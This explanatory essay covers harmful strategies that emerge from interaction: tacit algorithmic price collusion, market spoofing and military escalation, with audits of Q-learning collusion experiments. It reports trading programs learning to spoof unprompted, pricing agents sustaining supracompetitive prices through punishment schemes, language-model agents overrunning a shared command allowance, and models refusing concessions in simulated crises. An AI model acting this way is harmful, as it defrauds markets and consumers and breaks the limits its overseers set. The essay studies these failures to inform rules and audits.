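# Prohibiting strategies that emerge from interaction rather than from any single action

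## Which harmful strategies cannot be seen in any single action?

An emergent strategy is a harmful pattern of behavior that arises when several agents interact and cannot be seen in any single action. An agent is anything that chooses what to do, whether a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. Competition authorities see such strategies when prices stay high without any agreement to keep them high. Financial regulators see them in streams of orders that each look ordinary, and governments see them in crises that grow through small responses. Software that sets prices and trades without a person approving each step has made the problem more common. Most rules forbid a kind of act, such as theft or a false statement. They work badly when each act looks acceptable on its own and the harm comes from the sequence of acts and how agents respond to one another.

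Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road, with no third one nearby. Either could win many of the other's customers by charging a cent less, and if they kept undercutting each other, the price would fall towards what the petrol costs them. Instead, both keep their prices high for months. The owners have never spoken, their pricing programs exchange no messages, and charging a lot for petrol is legal. Something like this may have happened in Germany. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of pricing by language models, cites evidence that in local markets there with two petrol sellers, margins rose once both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

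A trader who owns shares and wants to sell them for more than the market currently offers might try spoofing. The trader places several buy orders just below the best bid, the highest price any buyer is offering. Other traders see what looks like demand and raise their own bids. The trader keeps moving the buy orders so that they stay near the top without being filled, then sells the shares at the higher price and cancels the orders. Each of these actions is routine in trading. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022), which describes these steps, also shows how much their sequence matters. A purchase, three buy orders, a sale and then three cancellations look like spoofing. If the same eight events are rearranged so that the trader places one buy order and cancels it, sells, places two more, buys, and cancels those two, they no longer look like spoofing.

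US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent. According to guidance from the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC, 2013), the offence is placing an order while intending to cancel it before it is filled, so strictly the spoofer breaks the law with the first such order. But an identical order from someone who would be glad to buy is legal, and the exchange's record of an order shows its price, quantity and time, not the trader's intent. An inspector who looks only at single orders therefore cannot tell the unlawful order from the lawful one.

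The last case is military escalation. In April 2025 an attack killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, and on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan. Breaking Defense reported that India's foreign secretary called the strikes "measured, non-escalatory, proportionate, and responsible". The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) reconstructs what came next. Pakistan appears to have sent drones that night. India hit air defence radars the following morning and described this as a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity". By the night of 9 May Pakistan was firing short-range ballistic missiles and India was striking more widely. The United States and Iran fell into a similar exchange in June 2026. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *World Insights* (2026) that each side presented its strikes as an answer to the other's. Language models are not obviously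 better at stopping. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they never chose even a symbolic concession when losing.

### Actions, histories and policies

An action is one thing an agent does at one moment, such as posting a price, cancelling an order or launching a drone. A history is the record of all agents' actions up to a given moment, such as every price the two stations have posted since they opened. Agents often have to act without knowing the full history. Pakistan publicly denied the drone attack of 7 May, so the Pakistani public saw India's response as new aggression. The Stimson Center notes that even Pakistanis who believed India's account may not have considered strikes on Karachi and Lahore proportionate to drones over much smaller Indian cities.

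A policy specifies what an agent would do after every possible history, including histories that never occur. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function that takes the history an agent has observed and returns a probability for each available action. For example, a petrol station's policy might be to charge a high price as long as the other station does, but to respond to a price cut by selling at cost for a week before returning to the high price. If the other station never cuts its price, no record will show the second half of this policy, and the station will post the same prices as one that would ignore a cut.

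Policies of this sort require a repeated game, in which agents play the same interaction many times and can respond to what happened before. The petrol stations play one every morning. A military crisis fits the term more loosely because each round changes the conditions for the next. For example, each radar India destroyed left Pakistan a little less able to resist the next strike.

The usual benchmark for competition is the one-shot equilibrium, a set of actions from which no agent gains by changing only its own action if the game is played once. Suppose two sellers offer the same good, it costs each of them 1 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 2. If both charge 2, either one gains by charging slightly less and taking all the customers. The same is true at 1.90 and 1.50, and undercutting stops being profitable only just above 1. A supracompetitive price is a price above the one-shot equilibrium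 price. A price can be above cost without being supracompetitive. When buyers see some difference between the sellers, such as one gas station being on the way to work, each seller can charge more than cost even in a single round of honest competition.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that players of a repeated game can sustain cooperation even when refusing to cooperate is the best choice in any single round, whatever the others do. In a market, a seller may pass up a price cut that would earn money today because it could set off a price war, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by responding to each other in this way, without any agreement or message.

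Huang and colleagues define the idea formally with two conditions. First, the agents' long-run average joint payoff must exceed the most they could earn together under competition, for instance in a one-shot equilibrium. Second, no agent can raise its own total payoff, with later rounds counting somewhat less than earlier ones, by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. The joint payoff can be calculated from records, but the second condition is much harder to check because it depends on policies that nobody played.

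Their own experiment shows how easily a measure of collusion can leave out the sellers' response to a price cut. Three language-model sellers, each with a cost of 10, set prices for ten rounds, and the researchers counted a run as collusive if prices drifted upwards or stayed high (15 or more). That happened in one run of five with plain instructions, in none of five when the instructions added advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when they also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking persona. The samples are small and, more importantly, a price of 15 does not show whether the other sellers would have responded to a cut. The sellers could also broadcast a short message to one another in every round, so the experiment did not reproduce the silent case of the petrol stations.

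### Why a program finds such strategies unasked

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a strategy by trial and error instead of being given one. It observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. In Q-learning, a common variety, the program estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, counting both immediate and later rewards. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries others, and corrects the estimates as results come in.

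A pricing program that is rewarded for profit and sees its rival's last price can learn that a price cut brings one good day followed by several poor ones. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained pairs of pricing programs that observed only market prices and their own profits. They could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of the simulations they had learned punishments that made a one-round departure from the high price unprofitable. Byrd rewarded a trading program for its profits in a simulated stock market, and it began spoofing without any prompting. Neither result requires a motive, because training strengthens whatever behavior produced the profit, whether it served customers well or misled them. According to *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), learning programs have settled on collusion-like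 outcomes in a range of settings, without communication or a shared design.

### What the subject leaves out

Explicit conspiracy can produce the same prices as tacit collusion, and conspirators can use software to carry it out. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Although the software set prices automatically, the sellers had made the agreement themselves, so an investigator could find evidence of it and the law could forbid it without any view on what posters ought to cost.

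Tacit collusion involves no such communication for a rule to prohibit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes firms colluding tacitly by observing and matching each other's moves without direct communication. The US Supreme Court, in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), called the process "not in itself unlawful". Some cases fall in between. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, a maker of rental pricing software, alleging that its product had helped landlords coordinate rent increases although no landlord had explicitly agreed to fix prices. When rivals feed confidential data to a common supplier, a rule can still identify that flow of information and cut it off. The petrol stations get their information from each other's price signs, which can't be removed in the same way because customers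 need to read them.

A single bad act hidden among good ones is a different problem, because inspecting each act can reveal it. If a trader makes ten thousand ordinary trades and one on inside information, that one may be hard to find, but once an inspector finds it, it is enough for a verdict. By contrast, an inspector could examine every price the petrol stations posted for ten years and find nothing wrong with any of them. Byrd makes a similar distinction about training methods. A designer can penalise a program for crashing a helicopter or emptying an account, because the damage registers at once, but this works poorly for failures that "arise from sequences of individually acceptable actions". The same applies to testing, since agents that each pass their own evaluation can still fail together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends running the assembled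 system over many rounds before deployment.

Accidental harm is the hardest of these to distinguish, because it looks identical to the customer. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call collusion "genuine" only when a scheme of reward and punishment holds prices up, and "spurious" when programs charge high prices only because they have not learned that a cut would be more profitable. To show the difference, they removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that no program could punish a price cut, in a market with a cost of 1 and a top price of 2. Programs that started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, and lowered them gradually as results fell short, still settled well above cost because they had failed to learn. Programs that experimented at random went down to about 1.07, the lowest price above cost that the set-up allowed.

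The same result can arise in other ways. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds it, without any threats, in simple software that estimates demand from a faulty model and then sets the best price for that estimate. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) describes another mechanism from earlier research, in which programs that learn side by side make correlated errors.

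The distinction matters because better learning can fix only spurious high prices. A seller that discovers a profitable price cut will make it, but when the high price is genuine, the sellers have already learned that cutting is unprofitable. The two cases can be very hard to tell apart in practice. When punishments did not support the high prices in Frick's simulations, a seller typically missed out on only hundredths of a percent in profit, which no outsider would spot in sales data. Calvano and colleagues also caution that field studies, including the German petrol research, typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices they find. The petrol stations at the start of this section might therefore be colluding tacitly, or their software might have learned poorly.

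In a crisis, a policy of retaliating for every loss turns accidents into rounds of fighting. The American strikes on Iran in June 2026 followed the loss of an Apache helicopter. Xinhua cites a US official as saying it was unclear whether an Iranian drone had hit the helicopter on purpose, so the loss may have been an accident.

### What a designer needs from a rule

A rule against an emergent strategy has to cover the pattern, allow honest behavior, and make clear what each agent may do. Any one of these requirements is easy to meet if the others don't matter. For example, an exchange could end spoofing by banning order cancellations, but honest traders would then be stuck with outdated orders whenever news arrived.

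Pricing is a harder case because the punishment that sustains a collusive price is itself a price cut, which competition law exists to encourage. A regulator that banned retaliatory cuts outright would stop a station from cutting its price in response to a cheaper rival. *Brooke Group* concerned a different accusation, that a cigarette maker had sold below cost to discipline a competitor, but the Supreme Court's worry that mistaken findings "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect" applies here too. Idowu and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents may give up useful cooperation if the penalties for coordinating are too indiscriminate.

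An agent can follow a rule only if it can work out, from the history it has seen, which of its next actions the rule allows. "Prices in this town shall not be supracompetitive" describes the harm well enough, but neither station sets prices for the whole town. Each sets its own and can say that it was only keeping pace with the other. "Respond in proportion" does address each side separately, but India and Pakistan could both have obeyed it in good faith while the exchange grew, because each would have measured proportion against its own version of events.

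## What must a rule refer to in order to forbid such a strategy?

A small market with invented numbers shows where the difficulty lies. Two sellers each pay 2 for every unit they sell. Every week both choose a price of 8 or 6, neither knowing what the other will pick. If both charge 8, each sells 5 units. If both charge 6, a few more people buy and each sells 6. If only one charges 6, it sells 9 units and the dearer seller sells 2. Multiplying each seller's sales by its margin gives the weekly profits:

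| | B charges 8 | B charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 8** | A earns 30, B earns 30 | A earns 12, B earns 36 |
| **A charges 6** | A earns 36, B earns 12 | A earns 24, B earns 24 |

In any single week, a seller earns more by charging 6 than 8, whatever the other seller does. If the other charges 8, it earns 36 rather than 30, and if the other charges 6, it earns 24 rather than 12. The one-shot equilibrium is therefore for both to charge 6, even though each would earn more if both charged 8. Because 8 is above the equilibrium price, it is supracompetitive.

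Suppose that each adopts the following policy: charge 8 as long as nobody has ever cut, and after any cut charge 6 forever. Whether a cut pays now depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is how much a unit of profit next week is worth to the seller today. The two courses open to a seller are worth:

- never cutting: 30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30 / (1 − δ)
- cutting now: 36 + 24δ + 24δ² + … = 36 + 24δ / (1 − δ)

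If we multiply both by 1 − δ, never cutting is at least as good as cutting when 30 ≥ 36 − 12δ, or when δ is at least 0.5. The cutter gains 6 this week and loses 6 every week after, so only a very impatient seller would do it. At 10% interest a year, the weekly discount factor is about 0.998. The punishment doesn't have to last forever, since two weeks at 6 followed by a return to 8 will deter any seller whose δ is above about 0.62.

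The threat is also believable. Once both prices have fallen to 6, each seller's best reply is to stay at 6, so neither gains by going back to 8 alone.

### One record, two explanations

When the threat works, neither seller ever has to carry it out, so the record shows 8 and 8 every week.

If each unit costs 4 instead of 2, a seller whose rival charges 8 earns 20 by also charging 8 and only 18 by cutting to 6. Charging 8 is then the best reply even in a single week, without any threat. It becomes more profitable than cutting to 6 once the unit cost exceeds 3.5, so an auditor who misjudges the cost can reach the wrong verdict. Sellers with a cost of 4 who never considered how their rival would react would leave exactly the same record as the colluders.

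An inspector who sees only the record of 8s cannot always reach the right verdict. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves that a decision maker can always choose correctly only if all the situations that could lie behind an observation share at least one correct choice. The record of 8s could come from a market where the right verdict is collusion or from one where it is innocence, and no verdict is right in both. Adding inspectors or letting them deliberate for longer doesn't help if they still see only the record. Even by picking a verdict at random, they can guarantee no better than a one-in-two chance of being right. Heng also tested the point on a language model, which solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17, roughly what guessing among three answers would give, and neither longer reasoning nor majority votes made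 a significant difference. Adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

In the sellers' example, knowing that the cost is 2 would narrow the possible explanations for the high price, but the price could still result from either genuine collusion or spurious collusion, which comes from poor learning. Telling these apart requires knowing what each seller would do after a price cut.

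### Why "play an equilibrium" forbids nothing

Requiring agents to play an equilibrium would not forbid the two threatening policies. When δ is at least 0.5, those policies are an equilibrium of the repeated game, because neither seller can do better by switching to a different policy. Charging 6 every week regardless of what happens is also an equilibrium, at any δ.

The folk theorem generalises this. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from the lowest payoff that the other players can hold a player to when that player replies as well as it can. The theorem states that if the players are patient enough, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than this minimum.

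In the two-seller market, the worst a rival can do is charge 6, and the best reply earns 24. Patient sellers can therefore sustain any achievable pair of average earnings in which both get more than 24. For example, both could charge 8 for three weeks out of four, and in the fourth week A could charge 6 while B stays at 8. A would average 31.5 and B 25.5, and B would accept this because the alternative is 24. The record would contain regular price cuts and no retaliation, which looks much more like competition than a constant price of 8.

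Stricter definitions of equilibrium don't help much. In a perfect equilibrium, carrying out each threat is in the punisher's own interest, and this is true of the threat to charge 6 forever. Fudenberg and Maskin credit the economist James Friedman with the general result that patient players can support any outcome they all prefer to a one-shot equilibrium by threatening to revert to that equilibrium permanently. They prove that the folk theorem holds for perfect equilibrium in every two-player game, and in games with more players under a condition that makes it possible to reward whoever carries out a punishment.

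In theory, a fixed closing date would undo the scheme. Neither seller can retaliate after the last week, so both charge 6 that week. Because that price no longer depends on what happens the week before, the same reasoning applies to that week and to every earlier one. Yet Fudenberg and Maskin also show that in a long but finite game, a small chance that a player is irrational in the right way can restore approximately the same range of payoffs. Making the sellers impatient would also work, but at 10% interest a regulator would have to freeze prices for more than seven years at a time to bring δ down to 0.5.

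The remaining option is to tell sellers to play the *one-shot* equilibrium. This excludes a price of 8 when the cost is 2, but a seller can follow it only if it knows the demand, its own cost and its rival's cost. Even then, there may be more than one equilibrium. With a cost of 4, charging 6 against a rival's 6 earns 12 while charging 8 earns only 8, so 6 and 6 is a one-shot equilibrium, as is 8 and 8.

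### Four things a rule can refer to

A rule must refer to something more specific than an equilibrium. It can refer to a single action, one agent's sequence of actions, an agent's policy, or the joint behavior of several agents. The choice determines what evidence an inspector needs.

In computer security, access control is a clear example of a rule about actions. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes it as requiring every operation to fall within the rights of whoever requested it. To check an operation, an inspector needs only the operation and the table of rights in force at the time. For the two sellers, the equivalent is a price cap of, say, 7. This cap ends the collusion because 6 is the only price left, but sellers with a cost of 4 would then earn 12 a week instead of the 20 they had been earning honestly. Whoever sets the cap needs to know the cost, though an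 inspector can enforce it without that information.

A rule can refer to a sequence of actions. Clarkson and Schneider give the example that a system may not write to the network after reading a file. Reading and writing are each allowed on their own, so the inspector needs a log that shows which came first. Software can enforce such a rule as events happen by refusing the write. Rules against spoofing can take this form because the spoofer places orders and then cancels them. Against the sellers, such a rule would achieve nothing that a price cap would not, because each seller's log is 8, 8, 8, and banning too many consecutive weeks at 8 only caps the price after a delay.

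A rule about policies can forbid the threat itself. It could prohibit any policy that prescribes a path of prices and responds to departures from that path in a way that makes them unprofitable, which is close to how *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* describes a punishment scheme. The evidence has to include how a policy would respond in situations that never occurred. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to this evidence. At the lowest, an authority has only price records, which show a single path through each policy. At the next, it can query frozen copies of the pricing programs to find out what they would charge in any situation. At the highest, it has the source code and training data along with the price records. These provide far more information, but may be hard to obtain and interpret.

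The answers to such queries form a map, which for the two sellers has four points, one for each pair of prices they might have charged last week. If both charged 8, both charge 8 again. After any of the other three pairs, both charge 6 and stay there. An inspector can see from this map that each seller threatens to punish a price cut, which did not appear in the price record.

A larger map can be misread, however. Eschenbaum and Meylahn look for collusion using only the map's shape, not the prices. For instance, they check whether most routes back to the usual outcome pass through one punishing state. They tested this on a market with three possible prices, where they could list all 101 equilibria. Their measures classed 28 as competitive, but 27 of those contain a permanent threat like the one above. Because prices never recover from a cut, the high price is an isolated piece of the map,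 and the largest connected piece looks just like a market that always charges the low price. An auditor who also had the price record would know to look at the isolated piece.

To forbid joint behavior, a rule needs a single record of everyone's actions and usually someone with the power to act on it. Heng describes three language-model agents, a planner, an executor and a verifier, that shared an allowance of 20 command runs. Each run was well justified, yet the team exceeded the allowance in all five trials, using about three times as many runs as allowed. When the agents were shown a running total, they still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. The overruns stopped only when the software that executed the commands kept count and refused the twenty-first. Five trials are few, but the difference between showing agents the limit and enforcing it was large. Heng concludes that a limit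 on several agents needs an owner who can refuse the action that would breach it, or else must be divided into individual quotas.

Markets often have no such owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that when agents belong to different organisations, their interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. A regulator or trading platform could act as the owner, but dividing a price limit into quotas would just cap each seller again. Collusion is also harder to recognise than an overspent budget. Anyone with the full log can count commands, but to tell whether two sellers are propping up each other's prices, they would need to know what both would have done after a price cut.

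### Rules that compare one run with another

Clarkson and Schneider provide terms for rules about what would have happened. They treat a system as the set of all the runs it could produce. An ordinary rule is a set of acceptable runs, and a system complies if every one of its runs is in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. It places a requirement on how a system's runs compare with one another, so no single run can satisfy or violate it.

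Noninterference, for example, requires that commands from users with a high security clearance not affect what users with a low clearance observe. To judge one run, an inspector has to know whether the system could also have produced another run without those commands in which the low-clearance users observe the same things.

A similar requirement for the sellers would be that a seller's next price must not depend on whether its rival just cut prices. If two runs are identical until last week, when the rival charged 8 in one and 6 in the other, the seller must charge the same price this week in both. A seller with the permanent threat charges 8 in the first run and 6 in the second, so the pair violates the requirement. Neither run violates it alone, because a seller who never changes its price could have produced the first, and a seller who had already planned a sale for this week could have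 produced the second.

This kind of hyperproperty is fairly easy to test because two finite runs are enough to expose a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that one can replace it with an ordinary rule about two copies of the system running side by side. An inspector could start two copies of a pricing program from the same history, feed one a rival price of 8 and the other a rival price of 6, and compare what they charge next. An inspector with a frozen copy of the program can do this, but someone observing a live market can't, because the test requires resetting the system.

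Some other hyperproperties cannot be refuted by any finite number of runs. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples requires a system's average response time over all its runs to be at most one second. However many slow runs are observed, enough fast runs might still bring the average down. A limit on a pricing program's average price across all its possible runs would have the same weakness.

If both sellers obeyed the requirement to ignore a cut, the high price would not last at a cost of 2, because either seller could raise its profit from 30 to 36 by cutting its price without being punished the following week. But if the rule only bans reacting to a rival that has *just* cut, a seller can wait one week and then punish. The cutter gets two weeks at 36 instead of one, and the threat of punishment still deters cuts whenever δ is at least 0.71. Extending the ban to every earlier cut prevents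 this delayed punishment, but it also stops honest replies to a cheaper rival, just as a ban on retaliatory cuts would for the petrol stations. For example, with a cost of 4 and a rival that stays at 6, a seller earns 12 by matching and 8 by not matching.

Better tools for specifying and enforcing such requirements still depend on someone first writing down how a price cut that punishes differs from one that competes. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for writing the requirements and algorithms for checking a system against them, monitoring it as it runs and constructing systems that comply. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents to satisfy them.

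### Agents that are safe only on their own

A regulator who examines each agent before release and lets the approved ones interact freely can still miss dangerous combinations, as two proofs from 2026 show. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) imagine two kinds of agent. One sends a number to another agent and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives one particular number, and otherwise does nothing. Every such agent is harmless alone, since the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message, but a sender and a receiver with the same number are dangerous together.

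No list of approved agents can permit every safe pair and forbid every unsafe one. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four must be on the list. But the list then also permits sender 1 with receiver 1, which is an unsafe pair. A regulator could still keep the public safe by refusing every receiver, but this would ban many harmless pairs. Franco and Gershenson also construct a case in which no agent ever requests the dangerous program. Two agents each run a harmless piece, and one passes its output to the other, so that together they compute the same thing as the dangerous program. A monitor attached to only one of the agents would detect nothing wrong, however capable it is. A monitor with access to both would at least have the relevant evidence.

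Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. Two agents that are each safe can be unsafe together, because each has one of the two capabilities needed to gain a forbidden third. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, but the structure it describes seems to be common. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once, although these combinations were not necessarily dangerous. The model also suggests listing the smallest dangerous combinations of capabilities instead of approved agents. Compiling that list can take a very long time, but checking a proposed group against it is quick.

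Both proofs rest on narrow definitions of danger. Franco and Gershenson assume agents that follow fixed rules and exchange messages, and they count a system as unsafe when an agent requests a program from a forbidden class or, in the two-piece case, when the agents compute such a program together. Spera assumes that agents never lose capabilities. Neither model includes profits or repeated play, so neither can show that agents pursuing their own interests would reach the dangerous combination. Experiments with real agents have a different weakness, since the agents may not have been safe to begin with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) relies on several studies of groups that behaved badly, but concedes that none established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

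Each seller's strategy gives the other a reason to keep its price high. Suppose a seller's pricing program uses the permanent threat, charging 8 until its rival charges less and 6 from then on. If a regulator tests the program against a rival that always charges 6, the program will charge 8 in the first week and 6 afterward, just as a competitive seller would after one bad guess. If the regulator approves the program and a second firm installs it, both firms will charge 8 every week.

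## What do pricing agents learn when they settle on high prices?

Theorists devised the permanent threat to show how high prices can survive without an agreement. A program that learns to set prices by trial and error might learn a similar policy, but it might also reach high prices without using threats. Much of the debate goes back to a single experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, they let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market and then examined the policies the programs had learned.

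### How the programs learned

Each seller in this market pays 1 per unit, and the products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Each program chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers only the two prices from the previous round. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and a policy lists one price for each.

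A Q-learning program keeps its estimates in a table, with one number for each price in each situation, or 3,375 in all. After every round it revises one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × highest estimate in the new situation)

In the main experiment, the learning rate α, which determines how much the latest experience counts, was 0.15, and the discount factor δ was 0.95.

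The two sellers with a cost of 2 show how this teaches a program to avoid price cuts. Suppose both charged 8 last week, and one seller's table lists a value of 600 for charging 8 again and 610 for cutting to 6. The seller cuts and earns 36. Its rival then drops to 6 permanently, a situation the table lists at 480. The cut was therefore worth 36 + 0.95 × 480 = 492, and the estimate for cutting falls to 0.85 × 610 + 0.15 × 492 = 592.3. This is below 600, so the next time both prices are at 8, the seller will keep charging 8.

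The programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less often over time. Calvano and colleagues ended a run once neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, reaching that point took 850,000 rounds on average.

A collusion index places the outcome on a scale from 0, the one-shot equilibrium, to 1, monopoly. Calvano and colleagues measured profit on this scale, and their sellers averaged 0.85 in the main experiment. With three sellers the average was 0.64, and with four it was still 0.56. Other researchers use price instead:

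collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

A price of 1.70 scores 0.5 on this version. The same prices usually score higher on the profit version, because profit changes little as prices approach the monopoly level.

### The forced price cut

The team looked for signs of a strategy, because high prices could also mean that the programs had learned badly. Programs without memory, which cannot react to a price cut, settled only slightly above the competitive level. Prices also fell when the programs gave less weight to future profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit index fell to 0.16, and the wide spacing between the available prices could account for 0.12 of that 0.16.

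After the programs had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn the most in that round, and then let it return to its own policy. In the next round the rival cut its price too. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival typically went down to about 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases.

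Calvano and colleagues read this as punishment followed by forgiveness. They were particularly struck that after a small forced price cut, both sellers went below the reduced price before recovering. They argued that a system only drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do that, whereas it makes sense as a punishment.

### An audit of the punishment

In 2026 Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso audited this interpretation in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, then froze the policies so that the programs could not learn during the tests. The average collusion index, measured by price, was 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775.

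The original finding held up. After a forced price cut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old pattern, in under five rounds on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Both teams observe this drop and recovery but disagree about what it means.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival cut its own price to around 1.51, even though its competitor's higher price would have sent it customers, and the same recovery followed. Epivent and Lambin had reported this earlier. The result shows that the cut isn't a response specifically to undercutting, though it could still be a threat. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply that the textbook permanent threat also punishes price rises, but they say they find it puzzling that programs would learn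 this by trial and error.

The recovery is also weak evidence. Once both policies are frozen, each of the 225 situations leads to exactly one next situation, so play must eventually settle on a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 pairs of programs, all 225 situations led to the same fixed pair or cycle. In those pairs, play would return to the usual prices after any disturbance, whether a price cut, a price rise or a random glitch. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same thing in 92% of their runs, but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.

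To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested pairs of agents whose tables were filled with random numbers. These untrained pairs returned to their starting point in 70% of trials, taking 14 rounds on average, while trained pairs returned in 99% of trials, taking 5 rounds on average. Training therefore made the return faster and more reliable, but such a return can happen without either agent punishing the other.

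One possible explanation for the initial drop is how the programs began learning. Calvano and colleagues set the programs' starting estimates to what each price would earn against a rival choosing at random, and a fairly low price does best against such a rival. The programs also gathered much of their experience of unusual situations early on, when their rivals really were choosing at random. A seller might therefore respond to anything unfamiliar with a low price, which would produce the drop after a price rise and the overshoot after a small cut. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

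### Do the agents carry a threat?

If a program had learned that price cuts provoke retaliation, it should avoid undercutting a rival that retaliates. The audit paired each of the 2,048 programs with a scripted seller that began at a cooperative price and, if undercut, switched permanently to the competitive one. Within four rounds, 1,577 programs (77%) had undercut it, and they never restored cooperation. This rules out a general lesson about retaliation that the programs could apply to a new opponent without further learning.

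The policies also followed little pattern when prices departed from the usual ones. A seller choosing its best immediate reply would charge somewhat more when its rival had charged more. Among the trained programs, the correlation between a seller's price and its rival's previous price averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. The small size of the table does not explain this, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment policies by hand in a table of the same size, and these worked as intended.

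They then paired programs from different training runs. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and it was about the same, at 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price. The programs had evidently not learned a way of colluding that worked with just any partner. But this result alone does not rule out threats. Two sellers that threatened permanent punishment but expected different agreed prices would also end up at the competitive price, because each would treat the other's opening price as a violation. Using partners whose original pairs had settled on the same price weakens that objection, but those pairs can still differ in the steps they take to return to that price.

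The most direct test of deterrence was to calculate each program's best possible plan against its partner, with the partner's policy held fixed. On average, that plan would have earned 17.5% more than the program's own policy. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs could not have gained by switching, and only one pair consisted of two such programs. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy usually lost money, but a seller that kept adjusting its price in anticipation of its rival's reactions could do much better. Finding the best plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's table, and a rival that was still learning might adapt. Even so, the calculation shows that the learned policies do not make every departure unprofitable.

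This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper, where about half the runs ended with both sellers playing a best reply and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Calvano and colleagues concluded that there was little scope for exploiting the programs, "no matter how smart the opponent is". *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* attributes most of the difference to the two teams calculating different things. By its account, the 0.2% is the gain from changing one price along the usual path and then returning to the learned policy, while the 17.5% comes from a plan that can leave the path and stay off it.

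Training also explains part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million rounds, whether or not the policies had settled. When they trained five more pairs with the original stopping rule, the available gain fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few for a precise figure, but the gain did not disappear.

### Genuine collusion or a failure to explore?

The audit summarises earlier objections to the punishment story by other researchers. Den Boer and colleagues showed that the same pattern, including an unprofitable price cut, can come from policies that are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. They argued that a proper test must check every possible deviation, which they did for a market with only two prices. Abada and Lambin traced high prices to the programs' incomplete exploration. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that coordination disappeared in a market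 with 20 prices when they paired programs that had not trained together, and concluded that each program had adapted too closely to its training partner.

Banchio and Mantegazza described how high prices can arise between programs that have no memory and so cannot punish each other. Each program chooses between cooperating and defecting, and updates only its estimate for the option it just tried. The estimate for defecting changes faster, and the two programs can end up alternating between the options instead of settling on defection. According to Calvano and colleagues, this happens only if the programs do little random exploration. Programs that explore more, or start from neutral estimates, learn to defect.

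Their defence of genuine collusion relies on this difference. A threat of future losses should work only on sellers that give enough weight to future profit. In the 2023 experiments, programs that explored at random and had a one-round memory priced competitively when the discount factor, the weight on future profit, was low. Their prices rose only as that weight increased, until they earned more than 80% of monopoly profit, which fits the theory of collusion. Programs that started with inflated estimates charged high prices even when future profit had almost no weight.

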